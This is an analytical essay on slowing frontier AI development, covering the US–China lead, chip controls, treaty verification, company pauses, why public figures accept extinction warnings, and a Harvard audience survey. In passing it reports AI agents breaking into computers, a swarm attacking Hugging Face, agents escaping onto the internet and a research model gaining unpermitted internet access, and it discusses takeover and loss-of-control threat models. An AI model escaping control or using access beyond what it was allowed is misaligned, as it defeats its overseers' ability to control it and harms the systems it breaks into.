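On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

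1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with the access an employee would have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can check compliance.

Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

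He also sets a limit on the second step, arguing that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

If the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed, while the follower carries on as before, the follower catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With a seven-month lead, America could stop completely for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before China caught up. So even someone who accepts the race argument and expects nothing from China in return can support a substantial slowdown.

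Few people in Washington seem to think of the lead as something to spend. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people there how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. They worried instead about hidden Chinese advantages, most of which Qian considers weak or irrelevant:

- *Talent:* Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
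- *Electricity:* China generates about twice as much as America, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computation.
- *Data:* Companies in both countries do their early training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Officials have used both a small lead and a large one as a reason not to slow down. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that America couldn't risk holding back its companies with excessive regulation, NDTV reports. Two months later Trump said that America was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". If a lead of any size counts as a reason not to slow down, the size of the lead isn't deciding the matter. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi puts the model about six months behind and complains that people often say China has caught up because they want to argue against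 any regulation at all.

### Chips and copied models

The calculation above assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. They might not, because they depend on America for chips and, to some extent, for models.

Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do up to 50 quadrillion, so China would need about 25 Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's on that measure. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions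 should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

Chinese companies benefit from American models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can pick up some of a rival's abilities this way without repeating all the work. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models aggressively. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies prevent distillation. But thezvi thinks distillation explains some of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it.

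Chinese AI companies learn partly by copying American ones, so if American progress stopped, they would probably approach the frontier more slowly than they do now. Once they reached it, they would have to advance without American work to copy. This makes it less risky for America to slow down alone than the calculation suggests, at least for now. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips, and the longer America withholds its own, the more reason other Chinese companies have to do the same.

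### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* adds that the ministry wanted "open and inclusive" development instead. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

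Amodei had asked for both cooperation with China on the pace of AI and continued limits on chip sales to keep China behind. The Global Times attacked the limits, objecting that the essay was full of provisions to contain China, so what sounds like a refusal to slow down may be an objection to the limits. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the obvious question from Beijing's point of view was what the cooperation would consist of if America wanted help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. It would be hard to persuade China to accept an agreement that kept it in second place.

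Chinese officials have also spoken in favour of joint rules. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in November he again urged Trump to work with him on this. Some Chinese scientists had been more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, joined Hinton and Bengio in calling for red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

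The two governments have agreed on a few modest measures. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September they promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but that it was not yet operational in mid-November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. On 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

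None of these measures limits how capable either country may make its AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a wider compact on human control. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. So the two governments can make deals about AI, but neither has shown that it would accept one that slows AI development.

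### "Every Debate On Pausing AI"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That is a good reason for democracies not to stop alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that authoritarian states join, because they wouldn't be building it either.

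Scott Alexander satirised this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a dialogue between a Supporter and an Opponent. The Supporter proposes that America and China pause together, under an agreement that each can verify. The Opponent objects that America would lose if it paused alone. The Supporter explains that nobody is proposing that and suggests several better objections to discuss, but the Opponent keeps returning to the unilateral pause.

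The objection doesn't contradict the proposal, which is for both sides to hold back. In the payoff example above, people who raise the objection judge that outcome by the score for one side abstaining alone.

Some readers called the dialogue a straw man, and the Opponent does have better arguments than Alexander gives him. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seems to give America a reason to stop building advanced AI regardless of what China does, so opponents suspect that supporters would want America to pause even if China refused a treaty. Supporters could address this suspicion by saying what they would do if China refused. Many real proposals are also unilateral, at least between countries. An American law binds companies that operate in America, and Amodei's second step covers only democracies. Still, the lead leaves room for some of these measures.

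### Cheating, hidden computers and cheaper methods

Better objections accept that the pause would be mutual but argue that it wouldn't hold. Each government would have a reason to cheat, if only because it suspected the other of cheating. Americans who distrust China point out that its political system is closed, so a secret project there would be less likely to leak to the press. But Edward Snowden showed in 2013 how much American intelligence agencies had hidden from their own public. The two governments might even deliberately agree to weak inspections so that both could continue in secret. Public companies would then pause while military laboratories raced, and independent safety researchers would have no access to the most advanced models.

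Working in secret might itself slow a project down, since it would have no customers to pay for it or find its faults. It would also have to stay secret for a long time. A two-year project would have only an 8 per cent chance of finishing undetected if inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month (0.9²⁴), and a 62 per cent chance if their monthly chance were 2 per cent.

If inspectors took several months to catch cheating, a country with a seven-month lead could still be ahead, provided it could restart its own work quickly. But the lead could shrink even if America and China both honored a pause. If they stopped training models but kept building chip factories, China could catch up on chips, leaving America in a weaker position if the agreement later broke down. America would therefore find it hard to accept an agreement that covered only models.

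Large computing clusters are difficult to hide. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their cooling, might draw 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment and the power lines. Someone trying to cheat could not avoid detection by spreading the work over millions of ordinary phones, because the chips that train a large model have to exchange data far faster than phone networks allow.

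Chips are easier to lose track of before anyone installs them. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, enough for a cluster that inspectors would want to find.

Methods that need less computation are the most difficult problem, because satellites can't detect them. Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a treaty limit of 100,000 chips would, after five years, allow what takes 3.2 million chips today. Counting chips alone would therefore work only for a limited time, and the parties would have to keep lowering the limit or, as MIRI proposes, restrict the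 research itself.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow down would require at least six kinds of checking, and most of them exist only in part.

| Task | How to do it | State of things in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the chips are | Register each one from the factory onwards | America licenses exports, but smugglers get round the rules |
| Find undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, informers | The tools exist, but no treaty gives inspectors a right to follow them up |
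| See what declared chips are doing | Inspectors on site, or devices that record the kind of work | Researchers have proposed methods, but rival governments have not used them on each other |
| See how companies train and test models | Evaluators inside the companies | Anthropic has begun, and OpenAI has said it will |
| Agree on what is too dangerous to build | Shared tests and thresholds | America and China plan to exchange testing methods |
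| Respond to a breach | A warning channel, urgent inspections, penalties | Only the channel has been agreed |

Inspectors would have to tell whether chips were being used for training or everyday use without seeing the models, which are valuable secrets. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the numbers they were working on. The company would later show how it had produced those numbers, and inspectors would rerun a random sample of the work to see whether the fingerprints matched. A company could still try to use chips it had never declared, so the method also needs a reliable register of chips.

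American companies have made more progress with the fourth task than governments have with the others. On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". Letting an American evaluator into Anthropic is also much easier than letting in a Chinese one. Checking an agreement between the United States and China would require both countries to open up at least a little, but when Trump was asked about sharing AI with China, he said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

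### Pauses so far

Some people building AI have asked for more time. O'Callahan signed the petition Pacing The Frontier in July, and two months later Amodei took the phrase for his essay from it. Sam Altman backed the essay. Elon Musk endorsed it but added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

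In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes the danger worse and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, because Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He wants regulation to change what companies can profit from. Amodei's second essay moves some way towards this by asking for laws that require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

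Two companies have paused or delayed training. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

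These decisions show that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals carry on, but one company can achieve little alone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", modelled Anthropic's delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Although this is an estimate rather than a measurement, it gives the replaceability argument some support, because in the model most of the time that one company gives up doesn't delay the field. The estimate doesn't cover a six-week delay by all the leading companies together, though even that would use up only about a fifth of America's average lead.

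### Missiles and germs

Governments that didn't trust each other have restrained themselves before. In 1987 America and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The treaty worked for most of three decades, but it ended in 2019, when America withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

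People who expect cheating on an AI treaty are right that it can go on for decades if the treaty doesn't allow inspections. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

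AI is harder to restrain than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, which have only one purpose, but a data centre has many harmless uses. Destroying missiles put nobody out of business, as limits on AI might. Both superpowers gave up little security because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas Trump believes that whoever wins at AI wins altogether. Anyone who steals a finished AI model can also make copies of it, which isn't possible with a missile.

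The main advantage that AI inspectors would have over germ-weapons inspectors is that the supplies needed for advanced AI are harder to get. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while anthrax bacteria will grow in a brewer's tank.

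## Why some public figures accept the warning

Governments will agree to limits on AI only if enough of the people who run them take the danger seriously. A growing number of public figures do. Their reasons deserve as much scrutiny as those for rejecting the warning, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. Some trust the scientists and company employees who give the warning. Others have watched AI agents break into other people's computers, or have noticed how fast the models improve. A few have followed the argument and accept most of its premises. And some already distrusted large technology companies, so the warning suited their cause.

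### What Coxon wrote

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything".

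He wrote in the thread that the people building AI earnestly thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". By his account, many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they felt they had to build advanced AI first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble, according to the Czech site Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026).

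Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI improves itself. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

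These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about what people inside the company believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues have mostly heard the same arguments from one another.

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the figure. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When she repeated the figure, he said "Yes", and she replied "Wow… oh my God", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also quotes him as saying that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent.

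Someone can consistently say that nobody can estimate the risk and still rule out 1 per cent. If they can't tell whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20, and find the two equally likely, they should act as if it were 10.5 per cent. To bring that average down to 2 per cent, they would have to be about 95 per cent sure that the lower figure was right. Ignorance can therefore support a worrying estimate, provided there is some reason to take the 20 per cent seriously.

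Coxon himself was a more limited witness than the attention suggested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His accusation of gambling was therefore about the decision to race at all, not about some misdeed he had witnessed. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. (In November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*.)

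Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". The comparison is partly fair. Coxon learned a lot about how fast models improve by training them, but that didn't make him an expert on viruses or armies. He is still a good witness to what his colleagues say informally, and much of his thread reported exactly that.

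He told the BBC that some AI workers were so scared of the instability rapid progress might bring that they were considering buying land. This suggests that their fear was real but not quite a fear of extinction, since owning land would not help them if everyone died.

### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 11 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to get the same message across, had already named the day after him. Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million in two days.

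Lichtenberg offers several explanations. One is that people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Another is that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Someone who already blames AI companies for a higher bill may be readier to believe they are dangerous.

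The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, says he doesn't know why Coxon succeeded where others had failed. He suggests several possible reasons, including the Hugging Face attack, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, or simply that AI had obviously become much smarter. Publicity helped too. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story on the resignation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety in 2024, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

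The petition of July 2026 helps to separate these explanations. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. By then the agents had escaped and opinion had turned against data centres, yet the political response was much smaller. Anger about data centres and alarm about escaped agents were therefore not enough by themselves to produce a large response.

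The September news included a famous mathematical result, a young man who had quit his job, and a current employee's blunt estimate of the chance that everyone would die. The petition had asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, a phrase people are unlikely to repeat in conversation. But a single comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, and luck may have played a large part.

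Lichtenberg also raises the less flattering possibility of an *information cascade*, in which people copy one another instead of weighing the evidence. In a simple version, people decide in turn whether to believe a warning, and each sees what earlier people decided but not why.

1. Suppose each person's own judgement is right 60 per cent of the time.
2. If the first two people both believe the warning, the third should believe it too, even against her own judgement, because two opinions outweigh one.
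3. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that.
4. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

The crowd ends up right 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²) of the time, or about 69 per cent, no matter how many people join it, which is only a little better than one person judging alone. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is almost no evidence about whether he was right.

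In October the blogger Zvi used a different term, *preference cascade*, in which people who already hold an opinion privately begin to voice it once they see others doing so (*AI #189*). If that happened, the opinions were people's own, and the number of people voicing them counts for more. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post. That fits either account, since he might have been copying others or saying what he already thought. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need to know what people privately believed in August.

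### Yglesias, Fry and the book

Some public figures had taken the danger seriously long before Coxon's post. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, Matthew Yglesias recommended it in a statement reprinted in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. He endorsed "the conditional claim" that releasing a true superintelligence with current levels of understanding would be "a profoundly dangerous act". But he wrote that he was not a "doomer", because he doubted that superintelligence was imminent.

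He gave reasons that didn't depend on anyone's authority. He couldn't see how people could trust a superintelligence not to displace humanity, or how they could keep any guardrails in place with millions of copies running. Simple arithmetic supports the second point, since a failure rate that sounds negligible for one machine may not be negligible for a million. If a million copies are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of slipping its guardrails, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63 per cent. This assumes that the copies fail independently, and the well-behaved copies might help to contain one that got loose.

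Yglesias doubts premise 2, that people may build superintelligence soon, and largely accepts premises 3 and 4. He found the book's proposed solutions unpersuasive and didn't believe that humanity was certain to die out. Because his stated doubt is about premise 2, evidence that superintelligence is close should alarm him.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's AI. The following Sunday, according to Common Dreams, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". A mathematical result is better evidence of AI's abilities than an executive's opinion, but this one is evidence only of what AI can do in a field where it can check its own work.

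Yglesias argues on his own site that most AI optimists are really "superintelligence skeptics". If so, they may disagree with the pessimists less than either side thinks. An interviewer could check by asking optimists to suppose that somebody built a superintelligent machine next year. People who say it would be fine are rejecting premise 3 or 4, and people who say it will never happen are rejecting premise 1 or 2.

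The actor and writer Stephen Fry called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "The most important book I've read for years" and said he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it. He gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the evolution analogy, the point about testing, or just the stakes persuaded him. He also didn't say he agreed with the whole book.

Counting the book's endorsements without reading them can overstate how many people accept its main claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also supplied a comment, which appears among the praise on the book's website. He wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, though he allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He thought the proposals deserved serious consideration anyway.

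### Politicians who talk about control

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have persuaded him. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He raised this fear alongside AI's effects on the economy, politics, warfare and how people raise their children.

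He relies heavily on what insiders admit. In another Common Dreams report, he said the heads of the big AI companies publicly acknowledge that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. Such admissions are usually good evidence, because sellers seldom volunteer that a product is faulty. The marketing theory weakens that evidence a little, since a product that sounds uncontrollable also sounds powerful. But OpenAI had little choice about admitting the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim had already made it public.

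Sanders is also reacting to the break-ins themselves. This is reasonable, because they show that companies can lose control of agents that are far from superintelligent. They are much better evidence for premise 3 than for premise 4, since people did eventually stop the agents. Someone who becomes more worried after a break-in should also become less worried after a long period without one. Anyone who would be equally alarmed by a quiet year, because they assume the machines are hiding something, isn't really learning from incidents.

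The warning clearly suits Sanders, who has spent decades opposing the power of the very rich. The release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill will stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. But Sanders seems to fear the machines as well as their owners. If he objected only to who owns them, public ownership would satisfy him, yet he and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, would forbid any person or entity to build a superintelligence, including a public laboratory. They also want international agreements to prevent it everywhere.

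Distrust of the companies leads other people to the opposite conclusion. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says the risk is "the technofascists", not the software, and that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". Distrust is a poor guide to whether the premises are true, since it can make one person accept the warning and another reject it.

The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the usual sense of AI that beats the best humans at almost everything. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale match people at a broad range of tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers them. A second part of the definition is closer to what safety researchers fear, because it covers systems able to plan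 and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona is the clearest example of a public figure who trusts insiders. She responded to Wang's post by asking how many more of the companies' engineers and scientists "need to warn us about the catastrophic consequences of inaction". She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian was more critical of the post, noting that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian broadly agreed with the warning, but he wanted people to stop looking to the industry for guidance.

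Barack Obama said much less than some of the coverage implied. CNA's *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* reports that he told a private fundraiser on 10 September that AI was moving very fast "in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". In the remarks quoted there, he does not mention extinction or machines taking control. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* reports that he also praised AI's promise for drug development and had met both Amodei and Altman. Pinker, who rejects the extinction claim, could agree with all of Obama's warning. The warning shows that Obama thinks AI needs rules, but not that he accepts premises 3 and 4.

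Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, went further in a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He warned that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, the same process that worries Hubinger. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

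Coxon and Hubinger spoke of everyone dying, whereas Sanders and Burnham emphasized losing control of AI. Politicians may find loss of control less embarrassing to talk about, but the claim is also easier to defend, because they don't have to argue that it would lead to extinction.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that September, distinguishes losing control from mass death. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happened. But "losing control" can mean very different things. It can describe a company whose agents get onto the internet for a weekend, or humanity permanently losing the ability to decide its own future. Incident reports might be enough to deal with the first, but they would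 come too late for the second.

### Whether to defer to the experts

Sanders and Ansari both argue that Congress should act because leading experts are worried. Most people have no better way to judge a technical claim than to trust experts, as drivers do when they cross a bridge. But expert judgement is most reliable where experts soon find out that they were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. AI researchers get practice at predicting abilities because they see how good the next model is every few months, but nobody has had any practice at predicting human extinction.

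The experts also disagree. Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording, and the average was 15 to 20 per cent. Averages are higher than medians when a minority give very high figures. If nine experts say 5 per cent and the tenth says 95, the median is 5 and the average is 14. Someone who has no idea which of the ten is right should use the average, but not if they think the tenth is a crank. So even someone who wants to defer to the experts has to make some judgements about them.

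Disagreement among experts doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero. If half of them say 10 per cent and half say zero, a person who trusts them equally should estimate 5 per cent. To estimate zero, that person would need a reason to dismiss the worried half completely.

Readers can also easily count the same opinion twice. In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but that he gave 10 to 20 per cent in public to take account of people who thought it was lower. Because his public figure already includes his colleagues' opinions, anyone who adds it to their figures as though it were independent is counting those opinions again. Bender's complaint that reporters treat whoever builds AI as the expert on its consequences raises a further doubt about whose opinions get counted.

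Some of the experts profit from the technology, but Smith finds the company heads convincing for that reason. They called for a slowdown even though it would let rivals catch up, and he takes this as a clear sign of sincerity. It is some evidence, but weaker than he suggests, because a slowdown could also help companies that are short of money for data centres. The company heads could also be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

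Smith also trusts experts selectively. He takes AI researchers' fears seriously, but when biologists doubt that AI could design a doomsday virus, he writes, "I urge you not to listen to these biologists". He argues that experts often wrongly assume that what is hard for humans is hard for anything. Before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, forecasters gave it only a small chance of doing so soon.

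That is a good reason not to treat the biologists' doubts as final, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. They say the data needed to design such a virus don't exist yet, and Pinker's point that thinking faster doesn't produce data applies here. Deferring to experts means listening to those who aren't alarmed as well as those who are. If anything, the biologists deserve more trust on this point, because AI researchers who predict engineered plagues are outside their own field.

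Researchers and the public may also interpret a 10 per cent risk estimate differently. According to Axios, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The public isn't really misunderstanding the estimate, though. Regulators would be very unlikely to let an aircraft fly if Boeing's head of safety told them the figure was only a guess because nobody understood the aircraft.

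Trusting the experts justifies treating extinction as a serious possibility and paying for better evidence, but not placing much confidence in any particular estimate of its probability.

### A ban, a treaty or a head start

People who accept the risk favour very different responses. Sanders and Ansari want a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. A former British Treasury minister responded to Coxon by calling for a multinational treaty. Coxon thinks a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary, but told the BBC that any slowdown would need coordination with China. He also says people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, yet the company continues to build AI.

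People who accept the same level of risk from AI can still disagree about whether to race China if they differ on the odds of winning. On the illustrative scores used above, mutual restraint is worth 80. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, a guaranteed win is worth 90 and an even race is worth 63. Someone who accepted that 10 per cent figure would want to race if they were sure of winning, but would want an agreement if they expected an even contest.

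Doubting that superintelligence is near doesn't clearly settle whether to ban it. Someone like Yglesias might think a ban pointless for now, but banning something nobody can build yet would also do very little harm, as long as the law is precise enough to leave ordinary AI alone. Sanders's proposal to pause all advanced AI would do far more harm, because it would also delay useful products that nobody expects to take over the world.

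Even politicians who agree on the need for international rules disagree about who should act first. Sanders would pause development in America and seek agreements with other countries. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, the magazine Business Quarter reported in December. America risks giving up its lead for nothing if it stops first, but companies will keep building if every government waits for the others.

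## What surveys and experiments show about changing minds

When Sanders or Fry explains why he takes the danger seriously, nobody can check whether that reason is what persuaded him. Researchers can get slightly better evidence by asking people to estimate the risk before and after hearing the arguments. They have tried this with the audience at a book talk, with AI researchers and with people who predict world events unusually well. Most participants changed their estimates very little.

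### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what an audience thought before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, summarising its case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

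About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both polls. Each picked one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median taken from ranges can only move by whole ranges. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

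People who knew little about the subject beforehand moved most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about it, and moved up.)

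Of the ten experts in the bottom row, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares call this weak evidence for a downward trend. The lack of increases could also be chance. If each expert had the same 22 per cent chance of raising their estimate as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be an 8 per cent chance that none of the ten did.

The audience was also very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority". In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent had agreed with the same statement. People who attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly worried about the subject already, so the results are weak evidence of how a random American would react.

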